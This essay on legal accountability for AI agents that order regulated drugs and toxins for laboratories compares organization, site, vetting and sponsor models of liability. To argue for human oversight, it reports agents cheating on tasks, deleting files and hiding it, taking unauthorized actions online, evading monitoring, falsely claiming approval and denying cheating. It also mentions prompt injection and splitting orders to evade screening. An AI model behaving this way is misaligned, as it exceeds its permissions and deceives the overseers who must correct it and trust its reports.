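Suppose the credential allows up to ten vials a month, and the agent orders ten when the laboratory head wanted two. The signature is valid, the quantity is within the limit, and the address is correct. She may have typed the wrong number. Someone may have hidden instructions to the agent in a web page it read (prompt injection). Or the agent may have decided on ten by itself. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary federal guidance on incidents with highly capable agents, would call only the last of these "uninstructed", because neither the operator nor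 an attacker directed it. The cause matters a good deal in deciding who should answer for the order, but the credential looks the same in all three cases.

The laboratory head could instead sign the order itself. Google's payment protocol ties a signed authorization to the contents of a transaction through a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. If she signed an order for two vials and the agent changed it to ten, the supplier would notice. Her signature is much stronger evidence of what she wanted, provided she read the order first. But she would have to sign every order, which gives up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

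A credential also proves little about whether the organization is genuine. If Larkmoor acts as its own identity provider, the supplier learns only that Larkmoor vouches for its laboratory head. A front organization could use the same software to issue technically valid credentials to its own staff, so the supplier would still need to screen the customer. Nor does a signature show that the FBI has checked anyone, unless the credential includes that fact and the supplier can confirm it with the government.

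### How often agents depart from instructions

The gap between authority and intention would matter less if agents almost always did what people wanted. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks, as a share of runs averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the tracker's figures for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1 percent), Grok 4.7 (50.9 percent) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8 percent).

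The highest of these rates is nearly 80 times the lowest, which suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal. The scenarios are not laboratory purchases, so none of the rates is the chance that an agent will order the wrong drug, but one example is quite close to the purchasing problem. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent assigned to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent evidently had access to delete the file, so a credential check would probably have found nothing wrong.

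Instructing an AI agent not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Explicit prohibitions and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. But four models cheated more after the warnings, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test equipment. Models may cheat more on offensive hacking tasks than they would when restocking a laboratory. Even so, a written instruction to buy only the sedative is a poor substitute for a supplier account that sells Larkmoor nothing else.

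An agent can also do damage without breaking through a barrier. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and that in 10 of those runs agents took 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet. In one case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. The agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*). The test environment gave them more access than their task required, so they did not have to escape from it. Larkmoor would make the same mistake if it gave an agent the company's full purchasing account to reorder one drug.

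Agents also misbehave in everyday use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2 percent included a severe case of evading monitoring, and about 2 percent included a severe case of overstating success. Some agents added code to a project's main version without authorization, and some falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. So if Larkmoor's agent writes in its own log that the laboratory head approved an order, the entry is weak evidence that she did.

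Questioning the agent afterwards may not help much either. According to Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026), the UK institute found in July 2026 that all five leading models it tested had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked. An investigator who wanted to know why Larkmoor bought ten vials would do better to start with the supplier's copy of the order and the permission the laboratory head signed.

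## Which model fits an AI agent that orders for a laboratory

The permission that Larkmoor's laboratory head signed shows what she allowed the AI agent to buy, but it does not settle who should answer if the agent buys the wrong thing. Lawmakers could adapt four models from the rules for human buyers:

- In the organization model, Larkmoor alone answers for whatever its agent orders.
- In the site model, Larkmoor registers each address that may receive dangerous items.
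- In the vetting model, officials check everyone with power to direct the agent.
- In the sponsor model, one named person accepts the agent's acts as her own.

According to MedBound Times, the rules on biological research do not account for AI-driven automation, and the rules on AI do not specifically address biology. How each model would treat Larkmoor must therefore be inferred from rules that lawmakers wrote for people.

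| | Organization | Site | Vetting | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the permission? | Larkmoor | Larkmoor, separately for each site | Larkmoor | The sponsor |
| Whom or what do officials check beforehand? | The company | The company and its premises | Everyone who can direct the agent | The sponsor |
| Who must act day to day? | Anyone Larkmoor chooses | Whoever runs the site's storage and records | Nobody in particular | The sponsor |
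| Whom does the law punish afterwards? | Larkmoor | Larkmoor, which may lose one site's registration | Larkmoor, and any individual who personally broke the law | The sponsor |
| What carries over from human buyers? | Bills, fines and the threat of losing the permission | The check on the delivery address | Criminal record checks | A person the supplier can call, who has something to lose |
| What breaks? | There may be no employee whose act counts as Larkmoor's | One wrong setting can affect every site | Control of the agent can change hands in minutes | One person cannot review hundreds of orders |

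### What carries over and what breaks

The organization model needs the least new law. The order is already Larkmoor's under the contract rules for electronic agents, and officials can fine the company or revoke its certificate whether a clerk or a program sent the order.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a similar approach in *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter to a Michigan drug manufacturer that had used AI agents to write its drug specifications and procedures. The company had sold drugs without first validating its manufacturing process, and its owner said the AI agent had never told her the law required validation. FDA treated the failure as the company's own violation, but also told the company that if it resumed production, an authorized person in its quality unit would have to review and clear anything an AI agent recommended. The letter is not a court ruling,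 and it concerned paperwork rather than purchases.

Larkmoor's clerk used to do some of that checking informally. Someone who has bought the sedative for years may question an order for ten times the usual amount, even if checking quantities is not part of the job. With an agent placing the orders, prosecutors also lose the employee whose act they would attribute to Larkmoor. A statute could fix the attribution problem by treating the agent's orders as the company's acts, but it would not restore the clerk's informal check.

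The site model fits an AI agent best, because checking the delivery address works as well for an agent's orders as for a clerk's. Its weakness is that one agent can order for every site. A clerk who misunderstands the rules affects only the site they order for, but an agent with the wrong reorder level could order too much sedative for five sites on the same morning, and suspending one site's registration would not correct the setting.

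Under the vetting model, the FBI could check Larkmoor's people much as it does now. But it would be looking for criminal records, and the more likely problem is probably a careless setting made by someone without a record. Control of software also changes hands much more easily than control of a company. A contractor could get access to the agent's instructions on Monday, change them and lose access on Tuesday. Under Rule 41F, a trustee who joins after approval already goes unchecked, and a check at application would miss far more changes in who controls an AI agent.

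The sponsor model resembles the HALT clause under which a registered scientist accepts a colleague's acts as her own. But the colleague has his own reasons to be careful, because he can lose his job or go to prison. An AI agent doesn't face those penalties, and it can place far more orders than a colleague would.

### Who directs an agent

The vetting model requires officials to know who directs the agent. Suppose Larkmoor's agent orders ten times too much sedative. A contractor wrote the agent's standing instructions, including one to keep three months' stock. The laboratory head told it about a large study next spring. The administrator who grants purchasing rights gave it an account with no quantity limit. The AI developer released a model that sometimes confuses boxes with vials. If any of them had acted differently, the order might have been right.

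A test modelled on rule 41F might be whether a person can change what the agent is able to buy. The administrator passes most clearly, since she can lower the limit or close the account regardless of the agent's instructions. The contractor passes if he can edit the instructions on his own, but not if he only types what the laboratory head dictates.

The laboratory head passes if she can overrule either of them. If she can only request supplies, she is just a user. But if the agent buys whatever anyone requests, every user has the power to direct it, and officials would have to vet them all. This would give Larkmoor a good reason not to set up such an agent.

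The developer affects how the agent interprets every instruction but normally doesn't know what Larkmoor wants to buy. There may also be several developers. *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) describes a laboratory agent that submits experiments on a scientist's behalf. The agent's builders wrote the software that connects it to the laboratory, but it runs on Anthropic's Claude models. If everyone who shaped the agent's behaviour counted as directing it, officials would have to vet people at both Anthropic and the builders' organization, most of whom would never have heard of Larkmoor.

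An attacker who hides instructions in a web page can also briefly direct the agent, and a background check is unlikely to cover that person. The vetting model therefore also needs technical limits on what the agent can buy.

### Should the AI developer answer too?

The developer may deserve some of the blame even if it doesn't direct the order. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a model's provider may know of a systematic limitation that the user cannot see. If the developer knows that its model confuses boxes with vials and says nothing, Larkmoor has little chance of guarding against the mistake. The developer can also fix the model for every customer, so that a thousand laboratories don't each have to discover the fault. It may also be able to pay for harm that would bankrupt Larkmoor.

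Developers also face few binding rules. Harvard's Belfer Center notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal system for reviewing the most advanced models before release, auditing them or reporting incidents. The threat of liability might partly make up for the lack of rules.

However, the developer doesn't know which certificates Larkmoor holds or who may buy for it. If Larkmoor gives the agent an out-of-date list of registered addresses, even a model that works correctly will send the sedative to the wrong building. A developer that had to answer for every such order might block all laboratory purchases, including lawful ones. And if Larkmoor runs a model whose weights anyone can download, the developer may not know that Larkmoor is using it and cannot switch it off.

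The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, takes a middle position in its brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). It accepts that developers may be well placed to add authorization steps, logging and human review for higher-risk work. But it argues that they cannot monitor the wider range of biological tools and that no single entity can manage the risks. This conclusion suits the group's members, though it seems right about purchases, because the laboratory holds much of the relevant information.

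A reasonable division would make the developer answer for known faults that it did not disclose and for safety controls that did not work as promised. Larkmoor would answer for what it let the agent buy. This division is an inference and does not appear in any of these sources, but it is compatible with California's AB 316, which lets defendants dispute their shares of the fault.

Some proposals for Congress concern what AI systems can do rather than who uses them to order. Pannu (2025), for example, recommended in congressional testimony that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation get the resources to track AI agents and autonomous robots in biology. Better tracking might show that a model often makes purchasing mistakes, but it would not determine who must answer for those mistakes.

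### The case for making the organization answer

The argument for the organization model starts from Larkmoor's own decisions:

1. Larkmoor chose to let an AI agent place its orders.
2. It configured the agent by deciding what the agent could buy and where.
3. It profits from the agent's work.
4. Whoever chooses, configures and profits from a risky way of doing business should answer for the harm that results.

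Larkmoor may not be entirely free to choose whether to use a purchasing agent. Its accounting software might add one in an update, or a supplier might offer its best prices only to customers who order through one. But Larkmoor could still block the agent from ordering dangerous items and have a person buy those.

Larkmoor cannot see inside the model, so the settings it controls may not explain a strange order. That is the objection to the premise about configuration, but Larkmoor can limit the model without understanding it. If the supplier's account allows two vials a month, an order for twenty will fail however the model arrived at that number.

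"Benefits" would be a better word than "profits", because a university laboratory may not make a profit but still saves the wages of whoever used to place the orders. The developer profits too, but it earns its fee from many customers, while Larkmoor gets the savings from this particular use and can decide whether they are worth the risk.

The general principle is more vulnerable, because a fine may not deter a company with few assets or worry anyone who works there. Officials could suspend Larkmoor's permission over an unsafe setting, but they may inspect only once a year. The agent could start ordering the wrong drug on a Friday evening, so somebody at Larkmoor has to be ready to stop it.

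### The case for a named human

The argument for a sponsor begins there:

1. Someone must be able to stop the agent before a dangerous order goes out.
2. People are more likely to step in if they have something of their own to lose.
3. A penalty on the organization may not give any particular person enough to lose.
4. Naming one person in advance makes sure that somebody does.

Software could stop many improper orders. An account limit works instantly and at any hour, so a person should not spend time on orders it can catch. But somebody has to set the limit and keep it up to date. A person may also notice an order that breaks no rule but makes no sense, such as a sedative for an animal study that ended last month.

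The objection to the premise about personal stakes is that the sponsor also has something to lose by stopping an order. If a delayed experiment could lose her a grant, she may approve a doubtful purchase and hope it is harmless. A penalty for ignoring alerts would give her a reason to investigate first.

Even without a legal requirement, Larkmoor could give its employees a personal stake by dismissing anyone who was careless. But that threat works only if everyone knows whose job it is to watch the agent. If nobody had the job, Larkmoor would have to pick someone to blame afterwards.

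A rule could accept a sponsor only if she can suspend the agent and lower its limits without needing permission, so that no one junior is made a scapegoat. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* argues that a human overseer must have adequate information, time, authority and competence, and warns that a nominal approver at the end of an automated process gives only an illusion of accountability. An inspector can test authority fairly easily by asking the sponsor to switch the agent off, but it is harder to guarantee that she has enough time to oversee it.

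### Four hundred orders a day

If the agent places 400 orders a day and the sponsor spends three minutes on each, she needs 20 hours. In an eight-hour day without breaks, she would have 72 seconds per order. Larkmoor could hire two and a half full-time reviewers instead, but that would defeat the purpose of replacing the clerk with an agent.

Automated research can be even busier. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that GPT-5's 36,000 protein-making tests took two months. That is roughly 600 a day, and a reviewer who spent three minutes on each would need 30 hours to approve one day's tests. These were tests, not purchases, but they show how quickly an AI system can produce more work than a person can review.

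Showing the sponsor only the worrying orders may not save any time. Thottunkal cites an estimate that DNA suppliers flag 5 percent of orders for human review, which would be 20 of the 400. Those would take an hour at three minutes each. But by the same estimate, a less serious flag takes one to two hours to review, so the 20 orders would again take at least 20 hours.

Larkmoor's sponsor should be faster than a supplier, because she mainly needs to know whether her own laboratory wants the DNA, while the supplier has to find out whether a stranger has a legitimate use for it. Three minutes may be enough if she works in the laboratory and knows the experiments, but probably not if she is an administrator in a distant head office.

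She could also approve the limits in advance instead of approving each order. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a laboratory agent that works this way. A person approves each campaign once, including its objective, method, candidate samples and budget. The agent can then run samples, analyse the results and repeat failed measurements without asking again. It cannot approve its own campaign, exceed the budget or alter the record of what it did. The system attributes its records to both the agent and the person who owns the project's workspace.

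*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) draws lessons from security incidents involving AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Under its more general proposal, people in named roles would set the agent's limits, review exceptions and remain answerable for foreseeable effects, without approving every routine action. A separate control system would check each consequential action against those limits and could stop the agent.

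Neither proposal deals specifically with dangerous purchases, but Larkmoor could adapt them. The sponsor might approve a monthly plan for up to ten vials of sedative from either of two suppliers, delivered only to the laboratory. Any other order would need her separate approval. If five orders a day fell outside the plan, she would spend 15 minutes a day on them.

The agent could still make a bad choice within the plan. Low limits reduce the harm, but some items are too dangerous to approve in advance. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends that laboratories require human authorization at safety-critical stages, and buying a listed toxin should presumably count as one.

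Even this may not be enough as research speeds up. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that as AI generates more research, more human experts will be needed to oversee it, and leaves open whether existing forms of accountability can handle the volume. A company that doubles its regulated orders may have to appoint another sponsor or slow the agent down.

### Combining the organization and the sponsor

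The sponsor's workload suggests that she should not have to answer for every order, as the sponsor model requires. A combined rule could instead make her answer for the limits she sets, the exceptions she approves and the alerts she ignores. Larkmoor would hold the permission, pay for harm and give her the time and authority to do the job. Officials would still check people with access to listed toxins, and suppliers would still deliver only to registered sites.

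The main advantage is that each party would answer for what it controls. If the sponsor asked in writing for a lower limit and the owner refused, Larkmoor could not blame the sponsor for the resulting order. If Larkmoor gave her enough time to check the alerts and she never looked at them, she would be responsible for that failure. Investigators would have a person to start with and a company that could pay for at least part of the damage.

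Several recent proposals contain parts of this arrangement, although the full version for AI purchases is an inference from them:

- *Know Your Scientist* (2026) is closest to the organization model. It would have research institutions vouch for their researchers and take responsibility for vetting them, as part of its plan for controlling the misuse of AI in biology. It would also monitor users for behaviour that does not fit their declared research.
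- *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of scientific AI agents, favours a combination of technical checks, human supervisors and institutional policies, with final moral responsibility remaining with humans.
- Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments. One of its creators, Haibo Chen, says the laboratory would need explicit human authorization steps and a way to pause experiments. Turner also wants good records of who authorized the work.

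Technical screening cannot replace the decision about which people to trust. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes software that screens AI agents' genetic designs before anyone makes them, but it leaves open who would issue credentials to users.

Government policy on high-risk research also makes both individuals and organizations responsible. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the director of the National Institutes of Health said the July 2026 policy would hold researchers, institutions and funders accountable for evaluating and reporting such research. The policy is a useful precedent for sharing responsibility, though it does not cover ordinary purchases.

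A combined rule would take a larger share of staff time at small laboratories. Suppose that training a sponsor and a substitute, writing the limits and keeping the records takes 200 hours a year, and that each employee works 2,000 hours. This would be 2 percent of working time at a company with five employees, but 0.002 percent at a university with 5,000 employees. The gap would be narrower in practice because the university would need several sponsors. Even so, Thottunkal notes that start-ups and smaller companies have less money for dedicated biosecurity staff, and often less experience with the problem.

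A very small laboratory would also gain less from naming a sponsor. In a company of two, the owner may be the laboratory head, the administrator and the only plausible sponsor, so investigators would start with her anyway.

Such a company can most simply avoid the burden by letting the agent buy gloves and pipette tips while a person orders the few regulated items. For a company that buys a listed toxin twice a year, ordering it by hand takes a few minutes. A combined rule should therefore apply only when an agent can order regulated items. It would still burden a small laboratory that uses controlled drugs every day, so lawmakers might reasonably let several such laboratories share a trained substitute sponsor.

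### A sponsor who leaves

Larkmoor's sponsor resigns, but the agent's permission runs until the end of the month. Under the organization and site models, the agent can keep ordering because Larkmoor and its addresses have not changed. It may also be able to continue under the vetting model, because the remaining managers have passed their checks. Under the sponsor model, the permission belongs to the person who left, so the agent should stop until someone replaces her. A combined rule could let an approved substitute take over immediately.

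Orders already under way are harder to stop. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) studies whether an agent's action is still authorized when it takes effect, which may be some time after a person gave permission. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, the user can withdraw the laboratory agent's power to act before its next step, but the stop button does not interrupt an injection that the instrument has already started. Similarly, Larkmoor can prevent the next order but may be too late to recall a parcel. For the most dangerous items, the supplier should check the permission again just before shipping.

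If the sponsor approved an order on Thursday, it seems fair for her to answer for it even after she leaves. But if Larkmoor forgets to cancel her credential and the agent orders more sedative on Tuesday, Larkmoor should answer for that order, because she can no longer stop the agent. The rule should also let her end her sponsorship by notifying the regulator herself, in case Larkmoor is slow to do so.

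### A sub-agent that exceeds its instructions

Now suppose the sponsor approves two vials of sedative, and the main agent passes the job to a sub-agent, which finds a discount for larger orders and buys twenty. The organization model is simplest here, because Larkmoor must deal with the consequences. The site model doesn't help, because the address is correct. Under the vetting model, everyone who directs the agent has passed a check, but none of them chose to buy twenty vials.

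The sponsor model treats the whole order as the sponsor's, although she approved only two vials. That is harsh if she could not restrict the sub-agent. Under a combined rule, she should share the blame if she could have capped the account at ten vials but left the limit at a hundred for convenience. If the administrator refused to let her lower it, the fault is Larkmoor's.

Several sub-agents could also cause trouble together without any of them exceeding a limit. Thottunkal warns that someone could use sub-agents to split a dangerous order into pieces small enough to look harmless. A sponsor who reviewed the pieces separately would not notice this, and each supplier would see only its own sales. Only Larkmoor can easily add up the orders from all its agents, so the company should be responsible for doing so.

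### A laboratory divided among three companies

The hardest case is a remote-controlled laboratory in which the customer, the operator and the site owner are different companies. Suppose Larkmoor is the customer, and its agent requests an experiment. The operator's agent plans the work and orders a toxin, which a supplier delivers to a building that the third company owns and staffs.

Each company could blame another. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a research roadmap, warns that accountability is diffuse when agents act across institutions, partly because it is unclear who must answer for an autonomous decision. FDA handles a similar problem in drug manufacturing by treating contractors as extensions of the manufacturer. It told Purolea's owner in a letter that she was responsible for the quality of her drugs regardless of any agreement with a contract facility. A similar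 rule for dangerous purchases would stop Larkmoor from escaping responsibility by outsourcing its riskiest experiments. But Larkmoor may not know what the operator buys and cannot lock the freezer, so it should not be the only company that answers for the purchases.

The site model is more useful here because the toxin has to be in a particular building, even if the people who want it are elsewhere. The company that keeps the toxin can register the building, control access and count the vials. But it may know very little about the purpose of the experiment, so inspecting the company would not reveal whether Larkmoor had a legitimate reason to ask. The vetting model could settle that only by checking people at all three companies, and none of the companies would know everyone who had to be checked.

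A sponsor at each company that uses an agent would work better than a single sponsor, since Larkmoor's sponsor cannot switch off the operator's agent. Larkmoor's sponsor would answer for the experiment it requested, the operator's sponsor for what it bought, and the site owner for storage. The operator should keep both sponsors' names with the order and refuse any request that arrives without a named sponsor. This arrangement is also an inference, but it would produce the kind of authorization record that Turner recommends.

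If Larkmoor were in another country, the operator would also have to consider export controls. In a paper for SIPRI (2025), a Swedish peace research institute, Brockmann describes remotely operated cloud laboratories as a challenge for these controls and recommends that governments develop guidance and contact the companies that run the laboratories. A foreign customer might receive only the results, not the toxin, so a rule that tracked the vial from the supplier to the freezer would not identify who had asked for the experiment.
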